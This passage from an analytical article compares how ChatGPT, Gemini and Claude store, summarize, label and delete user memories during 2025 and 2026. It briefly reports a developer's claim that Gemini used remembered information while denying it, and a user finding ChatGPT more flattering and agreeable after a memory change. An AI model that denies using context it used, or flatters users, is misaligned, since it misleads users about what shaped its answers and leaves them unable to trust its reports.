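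Even a well-edited profile does not answer the objection about control, because it can still supply a true fact at the wrong moment, as the Half Moon Bay sign suggests. Willison was also judging only one profile, which he had managed to print and which covered subjects he knew well. Khemani's profile contained a serious error, and neither man's account can show how common such errors were. Most users had no page where they could judge their own profiles.

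The feature also had benefits. Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who led personalization at OpenAI, told Axios that a nurse had suggested four vaccinations for an upcoming trip. ChatGPT recommended a fifth, based on lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. This is one story from someone responsible for the product, but it shows why a user might want an assistant to bring up information without being asked. On OpenAI's forum, one user who disliked memory acknowledged that many others seemed to get "real value" from it.

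Some heavy users decided that memory wasn't worth the trouble. Taylor (2026), in *Why I Turned Off ChatGPT's Memory*, argued that outdated preferences, errors and contradictions build up and make answers worse, which he called "context rot". In one of his examples, ChatGPT tried to make a website feature "as dope as possible". The phrase came from a Kanye West quotation in his custom instructions, where he could find and delete it, so the example is weak evidence that a hidden profile causes trouble. It does show that readable instructions can cause trouble too.

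Willison's stronger objection was that memory made it harder to understand how the models behave. It added a large set of conditions that could "invisibly affect the output", so two people could give ChatGPT the same prompt and get different answers for reasons neither could see. He could have avoided this in his own account by switching off chat history, but he was reluctant to because he wanted to stay close to the default settings and see ChatGPT as ordinary users did.

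## ChatGPT's memory summary, 2026: an overview that leaves things out

For almost 14 months, ChatGPT users could read their running profile only by getting the model to print it. On 4 June 2026, OpenAI launched a new memory system with a settings page called the memory summary, where users can read an overview of what ChatGPT remembers about them and look for mistakes. The overview is shorter than the memory it describes, and OpenAI warns on its help page that it may omit details.

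OpenAI calls the new system Dreaming V3. In 2025, background synthesis worked alongside the list of saved memories. It now replaces the list, selecting what to keep from a user's chats and rewriting it as things change. Users who prefer the list can go back to what OpenAI calls "the legacy saved memories system".

Plus and Pro subscribers in the US got the new system first. OpenAI planned to add other countries, free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan over the following weeks, and the rollout was still under way on 12 June. Plus and Pro users also got "twice as much memory capacity". OpenAI did not say what it had doubled, so it is unclear whether the running profile could be longer than before.

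### Revising a plan after its date has passed

An entry in the old list kept its wording until the user or the model changed it. Dreaming V3 is supposed to update facts automatically as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You’re going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

OpenAI demonstrated the difference with a user who asks for takeaway still available that night. Working from a stale memory, ChatGPT gives the time as 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends McDonald's delivery there. With the revised memory, it starts from the user's home area in California and suggests the Alpine Inn, open until 9:30 that evening.

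The new system should also handle conflicting facts better. Thurrott quoted an example from OpenAI's FAQ, in which the old list could hold both "I’m training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". A system that processes many chats together can infer that the injury came later and probably interrupted the training.

Changing "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore" once July has ended assumes that the user took the trip. If the user cancelled it and never told ChatGPT, the revised memory would be false. The error would also be harder to spot, because a reader in September can see that "going to Singapore in July" is out of date, while "went to Singapore" looks like a settled fact. Similarly, "Relocating to Lisbon (2026)" could become "Moved to Lisbon in 2026" for a user who never moved. OpenAI does not explain what evidence the system needs before it records a plan as carried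 out.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI tested ChatGPT's memory for paying users with three kinds of prompt, comparing its 2024, 2025 and 2026 memory systems. The recall test used questions that ChatGPT could answer well only if it remembered a fact about the user. In one example, a user asks what they need to buy for automatic flash exposure with their underwater camera. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check what fits. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two flash models, recommends a compatible trigger for one of them, and points out that probably no single trigger works fully with both.

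The second test covered preferences, including constraints (such as a vegetarian diet), facts that imply a preference (such as living near San Francisco), and instructions (like "don't bring up Stan again"). The third used prompts whose correct answer depends on how much time has passed.

| Test | Example | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | Equipment that fits the user's own camera | 67.9% | 82.8% |
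| Following preferences | Meal ideas for a user who once mentioned being vegetarian | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | Takeaway after the user has returned from Singapore | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These figures come from OpenAI's charts, as reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives the same values but omits the 2025 preference score, and adds that the 2024 list scored 41.5% on recall and 31.4% on preferences. The text of OpenAI's announcement claims better recall and a "substantial lift" in staying current, which is consistent with the direction of the results.

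The Decoder's phrase "success rate" suggests that the scores are shares of prompts answered correctly. If so, failures fell by nearly half on recall and on staying current, and by about a third on preferences. The 2026 system would still have failed about one in six recall prompts and one in four time-sensitive prompts.

OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts or explain how it graded the answers. It also did not say whether the same model answered under all three memory systems, so some of the improvement could come from a better model. OpenAI wrote that the model "is then rewarded" for using the right context. Developers also use that phrase to describe training. If OpenAI trained the system on similar prompts, the scores may overstate how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

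All three tests grade ChatGPT's answers but don't measure whether a user can find and remove a mistake in the memory. Khemani's false trip to Turkey could remain in a profile without lowering any score, unless one of the prompts depended on it. To measure correction, OpenAI could add a false fact to the memory of test accounts, then ask people to look for it on the summary page and correct it if they find it. Testers would then check ChatGPT's answers the next day and again after the profile's next revision.

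### A summary of a summary

The summary page gives its overview in prose, under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can make corrections by typing in a box at the bottom or by highlighting a passage. They can also tell ChatGPT which subjects to bring up and when. For more detail on any subject, OpenAI suggests that they "just chat with the model". Asking the model has the same weakness as in 2025, because the model chooses what to include.

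As Khemani points out, the page only summarizes ChatGPT's profile of the user, which is itself a summary of the user's chats. The Decoder missed this distinction, which is easy to overlook, when it reported that ChatGPT now builds "a coherent prose profile" instead of a list of facts and illustrated this with a picture of the page.

OpenAI doesn't describe the underlying profile on its help page, but it confirms that the summary is incomplete. It says a detail might be missing because it is less relevant, is "unsuitable for the summary", or comes from a source that ChatGPT does not display individually. OpenAI doesn't define "unsuitable". If the word covers sensitive subjects such as health, the summary could leave out what a user most wants to check.

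The two rounds of condensing lose different information. When the system turns chats into a profile, it can record a plan as something that happened, as it did with Turkey. The user can recover the original wording by rereading the chats, if they know which ones to open.

When the system turns the profile into a page, it can leave out details that would reveal an error, such as the overlapping dates in Khemani's profile. If the page had condensed the entry with those dates to "You enjoy travelling and visited several countries in 2025", Khemani might have found nothing to object to, while the model would still have been given the detail about the trip to Turkey.

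The summary page may also leave out whole categories of information. Willison's 2025 profile included usage statistics and a count of messages with "bad interaction quality". OpenAI's picture of the summary page covers work, hobbies, travel interests and community involvement, but shows no such statistics. OpenAI may have dropped them from the profile by 2026, or the page may omit them.

OpenAI says the summary "will update accordingly" when a user types a correction into the box, such as "I have never been to Turkey". Khemani describes the box as accepting requests to edit the profile, so a correction probably changes the profile as well as the summary, but the user can't confirm this without printing the profile.

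The model also receives a selection of what ChatGPT has stored. Memory can now draw on past chats, custom instructions, saved files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT searches these for relevant material when that seems likely to improve a reply. Two replies on the same day may therefore use different parts of the memory, while the summary page stays the same.

### Sources under a reply

Source labels let users inspect memory by starting from a particular reply. When ChatGPT began to list past chats as sources in January 2026, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's improved memory makes it feel way more personal* quoted an excited post from X: "Everything is being remembered and listed in 'sources'." However, when OpenAI introduced memory sources on 5 May, it acknowledged that they might not show every factor behind a reply.

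By October, the labels could point to a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or a connected email. Depending on the source, the user can open it, delete the chat, correct the saved memory, or mark the source as relevant or irrelevant.

These labels would have helped Willison investigate the "Half Moon Bay" sign in the picture of his dog. A label naming an old chat about local restaurants would have been a better clue than the model's own explanation, and he could have opened the chat to read what he had written. If no label had appeared, he still could not have ruled out memory, because the labels may be incomplete.

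Labels don't help users find a false fact that ChatGPT has stored but not yet used. They also disappear when a user shares a conversation by link, so recipients can't see which memories ChatGPT used in its answers.

### Removing an illness in 2024, 2025 and 2026

Suppose a user with epilepsy mentions the condition while asking ChatGPT whether night shifts are a bad idea, and later wants ChatGPT to have no record of the illness. Removing that record has taken more work with each new memory design.

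In 2024, the illness was recorded in the user's own words in the chat, and possibly also in an entry ChatGPT had saved, such as "Has epilepsy". To remove this information, the user had to delete the entry and every chat that mentioned the illness, and could check in their account that these were gone.

In 2025, the illness could also be in the running profile, perhaps as "epilepsy; asks about sleep and shift work". The user could still delete the saved entry and the chats, but couldn't check whether this also removed the line from the profile. The only way to set a deadline for its deletion was to turn off chat history, which also erased everything else ChatGPT had learned from old conversations.

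In the 2026 design, the user's summary page may show the illness, but ChatGPT can also retrieve it from more places. OpenAI tells users to clear it from all of the following.

| Place | What the user does | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Memory summary | Removes or corrects the statement | The chats and files it came from |
| Saved memories | Deletes the entry | Mentions in past chats; a log for up to 30 days |
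| Regular chats | Deletes each chat that mentions the illness | Any saved memory made from them |
| Archived chats | Opens the archive and deletes them there | Any saved memory made from them |
| Files in Library, ChatGPT's file store | Deletes a doctor's letter, for example | Chats that discussed the letter |
| Connected apps | Disconnects the app | Past chats that used its content |

OpenAI's list of places to clear leaves out custom instructions, although OpenAI names them as a source for memory on the same help page. A user who wrote "I have epilepsy" in their custom instructions also needs to delete it there. Connected apps can now include medical records, which OpenAI began letting adults in the US link to ChatGPT in July 2026. For health connections made since 14 September, ChatGPT can by default use the records when relevant, without asking each time.

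Finding every mention may be the slowest part. In July OpenAI introduced a single search for chats, projects and files, but a search for "epilepsy" could still miss a chat that names only the medicine. It would also miss locked chats, which OpenAI introduced in October 2026 and which are kept behind a PIN and hidden from search. Locking the night-shift conversation would make it harder for someone else with the user's phone to find, but anything ChatGPT had already remembered from it would stay in memory.

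Archiving chats, which Willison suggested in 2025, doesn't help either, because OpenAI lists archived chats among the places to clear. OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* recommends archiving to people who want to "hide clutter without losing important conversations", and archived chats stay in the account until the user deletes them.

OpenAI tells users to delete an item from the summary, but the controls it describes don't include a delete button for a single item. Users can correct a passage, choose "Don't mention this again", or delete everything. Presumably they remove the mention of epilepsy by typing a request into the correction box, then check what the system has written in its place.

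"Don't mention this again" is the easiest control to mistake for deletion. OpenAI says it "reduces future references to the information", so ChatGPT may still mention the subject, and the original source stays in place. The 2026 system scored 71.3% on OpenAI's test of preferences, which included requests to leave a subject alone, but OpenAI has not published a separate score for those requests. ChatGPT may also need to keep a note of the subject in order to avoid it.

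This may be enough for someone who is tired of hearing about a former partner, and it spares them from deleting useful chats. But it offers very little protection against a data breach or another person opening the account.

The strongest control, "Delete and turn off memory", arrived on 12 June. It removes the remembered information "shown in the summary" and stops ChatGPT from using memory to personalize its replies. The summary may omit details, and OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to those. The night-shift chat also remains, so the epilepsy may re-enter ChatGPT's memory if the user turns memory back on. With memory off, OpenAI can still make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

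Deletions don't always take effect at once. If a user asks ChatGPT about the illness an hour after deleting mentions of it and still gets an answer, they can't tell whether they missed a copy or asked too soon.

### The database and the dashboard

Some of the users who had put the most work into their saved memories objected to the new system on OpenAI's forum. Deltarune, in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, argued that an automatic interpretation of past chats can't preserve exceptions and priorities as reliably as a note the user chose to keep. Another user in the thread had saved rules telling ChatGPT when to ask for clarification, how to carry context from one chat to the next, and to patch a draft instead of rewriting it. After the change, this user found ChatGPT more inclined to flatter and agree, and could no longer tell which rules it was following.

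A third contributor called saved memories "the database" and the memory summary "the dashboard". In their hypothetical example, a summary might reduce entries about medicines, supplements and follow-up dates to "the user has insomnia and uses sleep medication". The concern is reasonable. Such details are rarely needed but matter when they are, and a system that condenses by apparent importance may drop one that has not come up for a year. The contributor wanted a way to pin such facts so that ChatGPT would always keep them.

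Comparing the memory summary to a dashboard makes the new design seem a little more open than it is. A dashboard's owner can normally open the records underneath it. The memory summary sits on top of the running profile, which the user cannot open, and the old list is a separate set of records.

A reply signed "Mark G." told Deltarune that the summary "is not intended to replace Saved Memories" and described it as an overview of past context. That is true of the page, which only displays things, but it is harder to reconcile with what OpenAI wrote about the system behind the page. In its evaluations, OpenAI lists the 2025 design as "Saved memories + Dreaming V0" and the 2026 design as "Dreaming V3", with no saved list. OpenAI also described the earlier version of dreaming as never sufficient on its own, which implies that the new one is. For users who accept the default, background synthesis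 has replaced the list.

The contributor who wrote about the dashboard asked whether the word "legacy" in the release notes meant that OpenAI would eventually remove saved memories. Mark G. wrote again that the feedback had gone to the team, but did not answer the question. The help page still called the list "legacy" in late October. It described how to switch between the two systems "where the option is available", with no commitment to how long the option would last.

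On 15 July OpenAI raised the limit on custom instructions from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for Plus, Pro and organizational accounts, which gave people who had used the old list for working rules more room to put them there instead. Users write these instructions themselves and can read them back word for word, as forum users had valued being able to do with the list. Custom instructions suit a rule about editing drafts better than a long medical history, and users have to update them by hand.

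### What legacy mode brings back

Going back to the saved list does not necessarily restore memory as it worked in 2024. In 2025, users could keep the list and turn off "Reference chat history". When the new system launched, The Decoder reported that people could still set the two separately. But in the forum thread *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, users who had chosen the legacy system complained that the chat history switch was gone. They saw one control for all memory and another for managing the list.

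One user developing ideas for a project found that ChatGPT kept inserting theories from an unrelated conversation, though the material was in neither the saved memories nor the project's files. The user had told ChatGPT to keep conversations separate, without success. Project-only memory would have kept the other chats out, but it also excludes saved memories, which several people needed in their projects.

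According to a user who contacted OpenAI's support staff, they first replied that the switch was still available. After the user sent screenshots from the Android, desktop and web versions, they agreed that it should be there and that something appeared to be wrong, and asked for a screen recording and a log of the browser's network traffic. The thread doesn't record a fix. We can't tell from a few forum posts how many accounts had the problem. The cause may have been a fault, or OpenAI may have been changing the settings for only some users. The wording on OpenAI's help page, "If your settings include Reference chat history", fits either explanation.

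For users without the switch, the legacy system works more like ChatGPT's 2025 memory than its 2024 memory. They can read and delete every entry on the list, but ChatGPT still draws on old chats in ways the list doesn't show. To stop this, they have to turn memory off entirely, which also stops ChatGPT from using the list.

### The controls at the end of 2026

OpenAI's help page from late October describes the controls above, and OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) for 16 to 19 November list no changes to memory. What a user sees still depends on their plan, region and workspace.

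Two changes in August gave users more control over where memory applies. Since 14 August, they have been able to switch an existing project between ordinary and project-only memory. Previously, they had to choose when they created the project. OpenAI warns that the switch may take a few hours to take effect. Shared projects always keep their memory separate. OpenAI doesn't say whether switching to project-only memory removes what ChatGPT has already learned from the project.

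On 27 August OpenAI changed temporary chats, which until then had never used memory. Users can now let a temporary chat draw on existing memories, custom instructions and connected tools. The chat still creates no new memories unless the user saves it, which turns it into a regular chat that ChatGPT may use later. The change makes temporary chats more useful for private questions that depend on a long history. But anyone who uses one to test whether memory influenced a strange reply now has to check that it is "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message, because they can't change the setting afterwards.

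## Google Gemini: saved instructions beside automatic use of past chats

Google added memory features to Gemini in much the same order as OpenAI did to ChatGPT, starting with a list of entries, then the use of past chats, and much later a page that summarizes what the assistant has learned. Gemini's list differs from ChatGPT's because users can write and edit the entries themselves. The information Gemini infers from conversations is separate from this list, and for almost 15 months users had no page where they could read it.

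### From saved info to automatic memory

On 19 November 2024, Google gave subscribers to Gemini Advanced, then the paid version of the assistant, a "Saved Info" page. Users could save facts or preferences by typing them into the page or mentioning them in a chat, and could later edit or delete them. techyes' *Google gemini chatbot memory* (2024) gives the examples of wanting only vegetarian recipes and working as an accountant.

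On 13 February 2025, Google let the same subscribers draw on old conversations. Citron (2025), in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, suggested asking for a summary of an earlier discussion. Gemini searched old conversations only when users asked it to recall one, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’*.

On 13 August 2025, Gemini began learning from past chats automatically. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* gives the example of someone who has discussed a favorite comic book and later asks for a birthday party theme "unique to me". Gemini suggests a party based on a character from the book. The setting was on by default and was first available with Gemini 2.5 Pro in selected countries.

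Reports differ on who could use it at first. 9to5Google wrote that both free and paying users in those countries would get it. But *Gemini app rolling out 'Past Chats' personalization to free users* (Li, 2026) described the 2025 launch as one for subscribers and reported that free users outside Europe began to get the feature on 26 February 2026. The UK followed later that year, again with the setting on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. In June, Gemini's voice mode, Gemini Live, gained access to memories of past chats, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026).

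Google renamed "Saved info" to "Instructions for Gemini", though some regions keep the old name, and "Your past chats with Gemini" to "Memory". Both settings are now under "Personal Intelligence", which is also Google's name for linking Gemini to services such as Gmail. The shared name makes it easy to misread what declining Personal Intelligence does. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* notes that a user who answers "Not now" still has the past-chats setting on.

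### What the user writes and what Gemini learns

According to an older Google help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, each saved entry has a menu with "Edit" and "Delete", and one switch turns all entries on or off. If a user wrote, "I may move to Lisbon if my partner finds work there", the entry would keep the condition, which ChatGPT's model might have dropped.

Gemini's automatic use of past chats has no such entries. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini refers to the chats in the user's activity log and uses them "to generate personalised insights". Users control this with the Memory switch and by deleting chats. A user who writes "Always give me vegetarian recipes" in the instructions can find that sentence again, but if they only mention being vegetarian while planning a dinner, any conclusion and its wording come from Gemini.

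The boundary between saved instructions and automatic use of past chats has become less clear. In the older design, when a user asked Gemini during a chat to remember something, Gemini added it to the list of typed instructions. Oberoi and AssembleDebug (2026) report in *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* that by October 2026 the easiest way to check such requests was to ask Gemini about them. They found an unfinished "Remembered items" page in the app, meant for text and images that users had explicitly asked Gemini to keep. Until Google releases the page, a fact that a user asked Gemini to save may be harder to look up than a typed instruction.

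### What deleting a chat removes

In ChatGPT, a saved memory remains after the user deletes the chat it came from. Google's rule for Gemini is simpler. Users can stop Gemini from using information from a past chat by deleting that chat. This works only if deletion also applies to the insights Gemini has drawn from the chat. Google doesn't give a deadline for this, or explain what happens to an insight drawn from several chats when the user deletes one of them.

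Google also deletes chat activity after 18 months by default, though users can choose three months, 36 months or no limit. Under the default, Google would delete the March 2026 chat about Lisbon in September 2027, and anything Gemini had learned from it should disappear too. A saved instruction about Lisbon would stay until the user deleted it.

Some copies of a chat remain after the user deletes it. If human reviewers have already looked at the chat, Google keeps their copy for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. A public link to a shared chat also keeps working until the user deletes the link, according to Google's instructions for managing activity.

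Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalize its replies, and Google advises people to use a temporary chat for anything they don't want Gemini to remember. Google keeps temporary chats for up to 72 hours and doesn't use them for personalization or to train its models. But users have to anticipate the need for one, and someone who mentions epilepsy halfway through a regular chat about night shifts has already added it to their chat history.

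### Gmail, Photos and other Google services

Android Authority (2026) reported that on 14 January 2026 Google began letting paying subscribers in the US connect Gemini to their other Google data. The connection is optional and can cover Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history, and saved data from Search and Maps. In one example from Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Gemini finds a minivan's license plate number in the owner's photos.

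No context window could hold all of this. Google's white paper *Building Personal Intelligence* calls this the "context packing problem", and Android Authority reports that Gemini picks out only the most relevant information when it needs it. The text the model receives can therefore change from one question to the next. A settings page could show what Gemini has inferred about a user, but not which emails the model will read to answer a future question.

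Connected services also make it harder to remove a fact. In March 2026 Google told users to delete every chat containing the fact and to disconnect the app that held it. If they did only one of these, Gemini might find the fact again in the remaining source. Someone whose epilepsy is mentioned in a clinic's letter in Gmail would have to disconnect Google Workspace, which also cuts Gemini off from their calendar and documents. They could delete the letter instead, but Google warns that such a change may take days to affect Gemini.

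When Notebookcheck's *AI that remembers* compared the three assistants in 2026, Gemini could remember European users' preferences but couldn't access their other Google data, so those users had less to disconnect.

### Memories from another assistant

In 2026 Google also gave people two ways to bring memories from a rival assistant into Gemini. Google's *Make the switch* describes one, in which Gemini supplies a prompt for the user to paste into the old assistant. That assistant writes a summary of its memories about the user, who then pastes the summary into Gemini. Users can instead upload a ZIP file of old chats.

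The pasted summary is convenient, and the user can read and correct it before importing it, but it can also carry over mistakes. If Khemani had imported his ChatGPT profile, Gemini could have received "travelled to Turkey" as a fact, without the conversations behind it. A ZIP file would include those conversations, so he could check the claim, but Gemini would have to interpret them again and might make the same error.

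Khemani complains that every assistant builds its own memory of him, so he has to update each one separately when something in his life changes. Importing memories saves him from starting over, but the copies don't stay in sync, so a correction he later makes in Gemini won't reach ChatGPT.

Google stores imported material with the user's other Gemini activity and can use it to train models. Users can delete imported chats one at a time, or remove everything that came from one ZIP file.

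### The memory summary of November 2026

In November 2026, Gemini users got a page showing what the assistant had inferred about them. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reported on 10 November that the page sorts personal details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit or remove details and see a history of changes.

Google's support page limits the feature to adults in the US who have a paid plan and use English, but Keverenge opened it in a browser from outside the US with a free account. The feature also requires Keep Activity, the setting under which Google saves chats and uses them to improve its models, with some human review. So people who have turned that setting off to keep their chats out of training can't use the feature to check what Gemini remembers.

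Gemini generates the summary on this page when the user opens it, so it may be as incomplete as ChatGPT's. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, therefore goes too far in describing the page as a way to check "exactly what Gemini knows". The page reported in English that Ellis had two cats, which Ellis had mentioned in an Afrikaans conversation. It still gave a fuller picture than asking Gemini in a chat, which Ellis found inconsistent.

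Ellis then tested deletion by typing, "Remove the fact that I have two cats." In this one trial, Gemini could no longer answer when asked how many cats she had, but it still had access to some record that she had changed her memory summary about cats. That is harmless for cats, but if a user removed "has epilepsy" and Gemini kept a record of a change about epilepsy, it would still hold most of what the user wanted to delete.

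### Labels that can be wrong

Gemini can also show under a reply when it has used memory. According to Google's older help page on saved info, the label "Your saved info" usually appears under "Sources and related content" when Gemini has used an entry. The label for old conversations is "Previous chats", according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. Google warns on both pages that Gemini may "display this label incorrectly".

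This is broader than OpenAI's warning about missing labels. It also covers labels that appear when memory wasn't used, so users can't tell for certain from the label whether a response used memory.

Users can ask Gemini whether it used past chats, and Li gives a sample question, but the answer is weak evidence of whether it did. In late 2025 a developer reported on the forum Hacker News that Gemini had used remembered information while denying it. In a copy of the thread on Frontpage, one commenter objected that the evidence came from the model's displayed "thinking", which isn't a reliable account of what a model does. Another thought it reasonable for Google to tell Gemini not to mention its memory, because replies that kept citing the user's file would feel impersonal. Such an instruction, if it exists, would make a truthful answer to Li's question less likely.

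A better check is the option "Try without personalization", which Google described in March 2026. It regenerates a personalized reply without past chats, instructions or connected apps. If Gemini recommends a Portuguese course in the original reply but gives general advice in the new one, personalization probably made the difference. Repeating the comparison would not show which source mattered, because the option removes them all at once.

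### Dates on each memory

Khemani found that Gemini, like ChatGPT, keeps a running profile, but also records when it created and last updated each memory in the profile. He mentions this only briefly in his talk and shows no example.

If users could see these dates, they could trace and check memories much more easily. For example, if Gemini had created "Relocating to Lisbon" on 12 March and updated it on 3 June, the user could find "thinking of moving" in the chats from around 12 March, then look in early June for what prompted the update. Users would know to check a travel plan that Gemini hadn't updated for six months. Dates would also help them test deletion. If a user deleted the March chat and the memory created that day was still there weeks later, the deletion probably didn't extend to memories.

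The dates would show when Gemini recorded something, but not whether it was true, so Khemani's imaginary trip to Turkey could have had accurate dates. An update time also wouldn't show the earlier wording, and if Gemini renewed the time whenever it rewrote the profile, old facts would look recent. The history of changes on the new summary page might include the earlier versions, but Keverenge doesn't say whether it covers Gemini's own revisions or only the user's edits.

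### The five questions put to both layers

| Question | Instructions the user writes | What Gemini learns from chats |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user see the text the model reads? | They can read every entry, and the model probably receives the same words | Only a generated summary, where available |
| Can the user trace it to a chat? | A typed entry has no chat behind it | Partly, through labels that may be wrong; creation dates would help |
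| Can the user change it? | Yes, word by word | Yes, through the summary, but its effect on the stored memory is unclear |
| Can the user delete it with a known result? | The entry goes, but chats that mention the fact remain | Deleting the chat should stop its use, with no stated deadline; connected apps may still hold the fact |
| Can the user take a copy for an outside check? | Yes, by copying the entries | They can copy the summary, but not necessarily the memory behind it |

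The last question matters most to outside researchers. In its privacy notice, Google lists "chat summaries and personalised insights" among the data it collects, so these exist as records separate from the chats. If an export included these records and their dates, researchers could compare each insight with the conversation it came from. The summary page shows only Gemini's latest description of the records.

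## Anthropic's Claude: from visible search to a summary and then to separate entries

OpenAI and Google began with a list of saved facts and later added automatic use of past chats. Anthropic went in almost the reverse order: Claude first searched old conversations, then gained a running profile, and in July 2026 moved to separate entries that users can open and delete one at a time. Users could read Claude's profile from the start, unlike ChatGPT's.

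### Searches the user could watch

From 11 August 2025, customers on the Max, Team and Enterprise plans could have Claude search their past conversations, according to Anthropic's release notes. Claude had no profile or list of facts, so each chat began with nothing from earlier ones in the context window. When Willison asked Claude to list its tools, it listed "conversation_search" for searching by topic and "recent_chats" for searching by date.

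Each search appeared on screen as a step in the conversation, and Claude's citations now link to the original chats, with an option to delete them. In those first weeks, users could also tell that a reply drew on no earlier chat if no search appeared. ChatGPT's users could be sure of that only if they turned memory off.

Accounts differ on what triggered a search. Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* reported that Claude consulted old chats only when the user asked, and Business Today (2025) attributed a similar explanation to Anthropic spokesperson Ryan Donegan. Khemani later wrote that the model decided when it needed history. Both could be right, because the model has to judge whether a question like "Which course fits my plans?" is a request to search past chats.

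Claude can also miss relevant remarks because it searches either the chats outside projects or those within a single project. A search from an ordinary chat would not find a remark about Lisbon in a travel project.

### A profile that users could open

Anthropic announced a running profile for Claude on 11 September 2025, the same day Khemani published a post describing Claude's memory as the opposite of ChatGPT's. Team accounts got the profile first, followed by Enterprise on 18 September, Max on 23 October and Pro over the next two weeks. Free users got it on 2 March 2026 but did not get search, which Anthropic still reserves for paying customers, so they received only the form of memory that was harder to trace.

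Anthropic called the profile a "memory summary". The summary was the profile itself, whereas ChatGPT's summary page is an overview of a longer text. Every 24 hours, a background process rewrote it from the user's chats outside projects, and Claude received it in each new conversation outside projects. Users could ask for changes, see a list of their earlier edits, and remove any that no longer applied.

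Claude's summary merged information from different chats. A sentence such as "The user is moving to Lisbon and comparing visas" might draw on three conversations without linking to any of them. For organizations, Claude also kept a short summary of each chat, and an export included these summaries, each linked to its original conversation. Someone with the export could compare a chat, its short summary and the merged summary to find where "thinking of moving" had become "is moving". The settings page did not let users trace a statement back in this way.

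Deleting a chat also removed its contents from the profile within 24 hours. *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*, Glennon's guide for Syracuse University, recommended deleting chats about one-time tasks, so that an hour spent on catering wouldn't affect Claude's later suggestions. The guide also suggested logging in to Claude from the browser's incognito mode, but this would not have helped, because that mode keeps the browser from saving a history while Claude's servers still receive an ordinary chat. Claude has its own incognito chats, which users open with a ghost icon.

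### Anthropic's word and Khemani's

Anthropic told users in its September announcement, *Bringing memory to teams at work*, that they could see "exactly what Claude remembers" from their conversations. In October, the company called Claude "fully transparent" and promised an "actual synthesis" instead of "vague summaries", according to Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade*. A synthesis of many chats is also a summary, so the difference is smaller than it sounds.

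Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) repeated as fact the claim that users could see exactly what Claude remembered. Willison was glad to hear that the feature was "fully transparent", but said he hadn't used it because his subscription did not include it.

Khemani's evidence is better because he had studied both products. He found Claude's raw profile in its settings, where anyone could read it, but had to get the model to reveal ChatGPT's. His talk doesn't describe comparing Claude's page word for word with its context window. Still, his finding shows that a company can generate a profile automatically and let the user read it, so automation doesn't explain why ChatGPT's users can't open theirs.

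Anthropic also said it had tested memory in sensitive areas before the October release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces memory feature for Claude Pro and Maxinder function for Claude*. It looked at whether memory would reinforce harmful patterns in conversations. Such tests examine how Claude behaves with a memory, but they don't show whether the page is complete.

### A shorter profile, revised more often

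Khemani reported that Claude's profile was about 1,000 tokens of complete sentences, revised every 24 hours, while ChatGPT's was almost 4,000 tokens of dense keywords, revised every few days. These are an outsider's observations up to mid-2026, and neither company has promised those lengths. Anthropic confirms the 24-hour schedule on its help page.

He explains the difference as two ways of using computing power. If a user starts 100 chats in a month, Claude's model would read about 100,000 tokens of profile, and the system would revise the profile 30 times. ChatGPT's model would read about 400,000 tokens, and its system would revise the profile ten times if "every few days" means every three.

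Claude's version was also easier to check. A thousand tokens is roughly 750 words, which takes a few minutes to read, and someone who corrected a mistake could see the next day whether the correction had survived. Full sentences also normally make clear how facts are connected, while a note like "Relocating to Lisbon; partner job search" leaves the reader to guess. But a profile a quarter as long has to leave more out.

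### Entries written during the chat

On 10 July 2026 Anthropic replaced the daily summary with individual entries, sorted into categories, which Claude reads and updates during conversations. On 25 August it added a settings page that lists the entries under "Topics". According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, each entry is a short file, so it can hold more than one fact. Claude Cowork, the part of the product that carries out longer tasks such as writing reports, now uses the same memory when it runs in the cloud.

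If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation has the new date. Users can open, change or delete any topic without affecting the others.

What Anthropic calls editing doesn't necessarily involve typing the new wording. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* describes pressing the edit icon and then telling Claude in a prompt bar what to change. The model rewrites the file, so a careful user will reopen it to check it, which is quicker with one short file than with a whole profile.

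The migration could lose information. Anthropic told users who thought Claude had forgotten something to export their old memory from settings, paste it back into a chat and highlight the missing part. This option was open until 9 September, 61 days after the switch. Users had to notice the gap first, which is hard when they seldom mention the forgotten fact. A small number of Team and Enterprise organizations still use the summary.

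### Deleting the chat no longer deletes the memory

With the summary, a user who deleted the March chat about visas could expect Lisbon to be removed from Claude's memory within a day. With separate entries, the user has to delete the memory as well as the chat. ChatGPT's saved memories had worked this way since 2024. Anyone who followed Glennon's catering advice after July would have deleted the chat, but the memory of the sandwich platters would have remained.

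Anthropic was slow to make clear that deleting a chat does not delete the memory entries drawn from it. For a time, it told users on its help page that Claude's memory "reflects changes to your conversations as they happen", directly above a warning that those entries would remain. It later removed the first statement.

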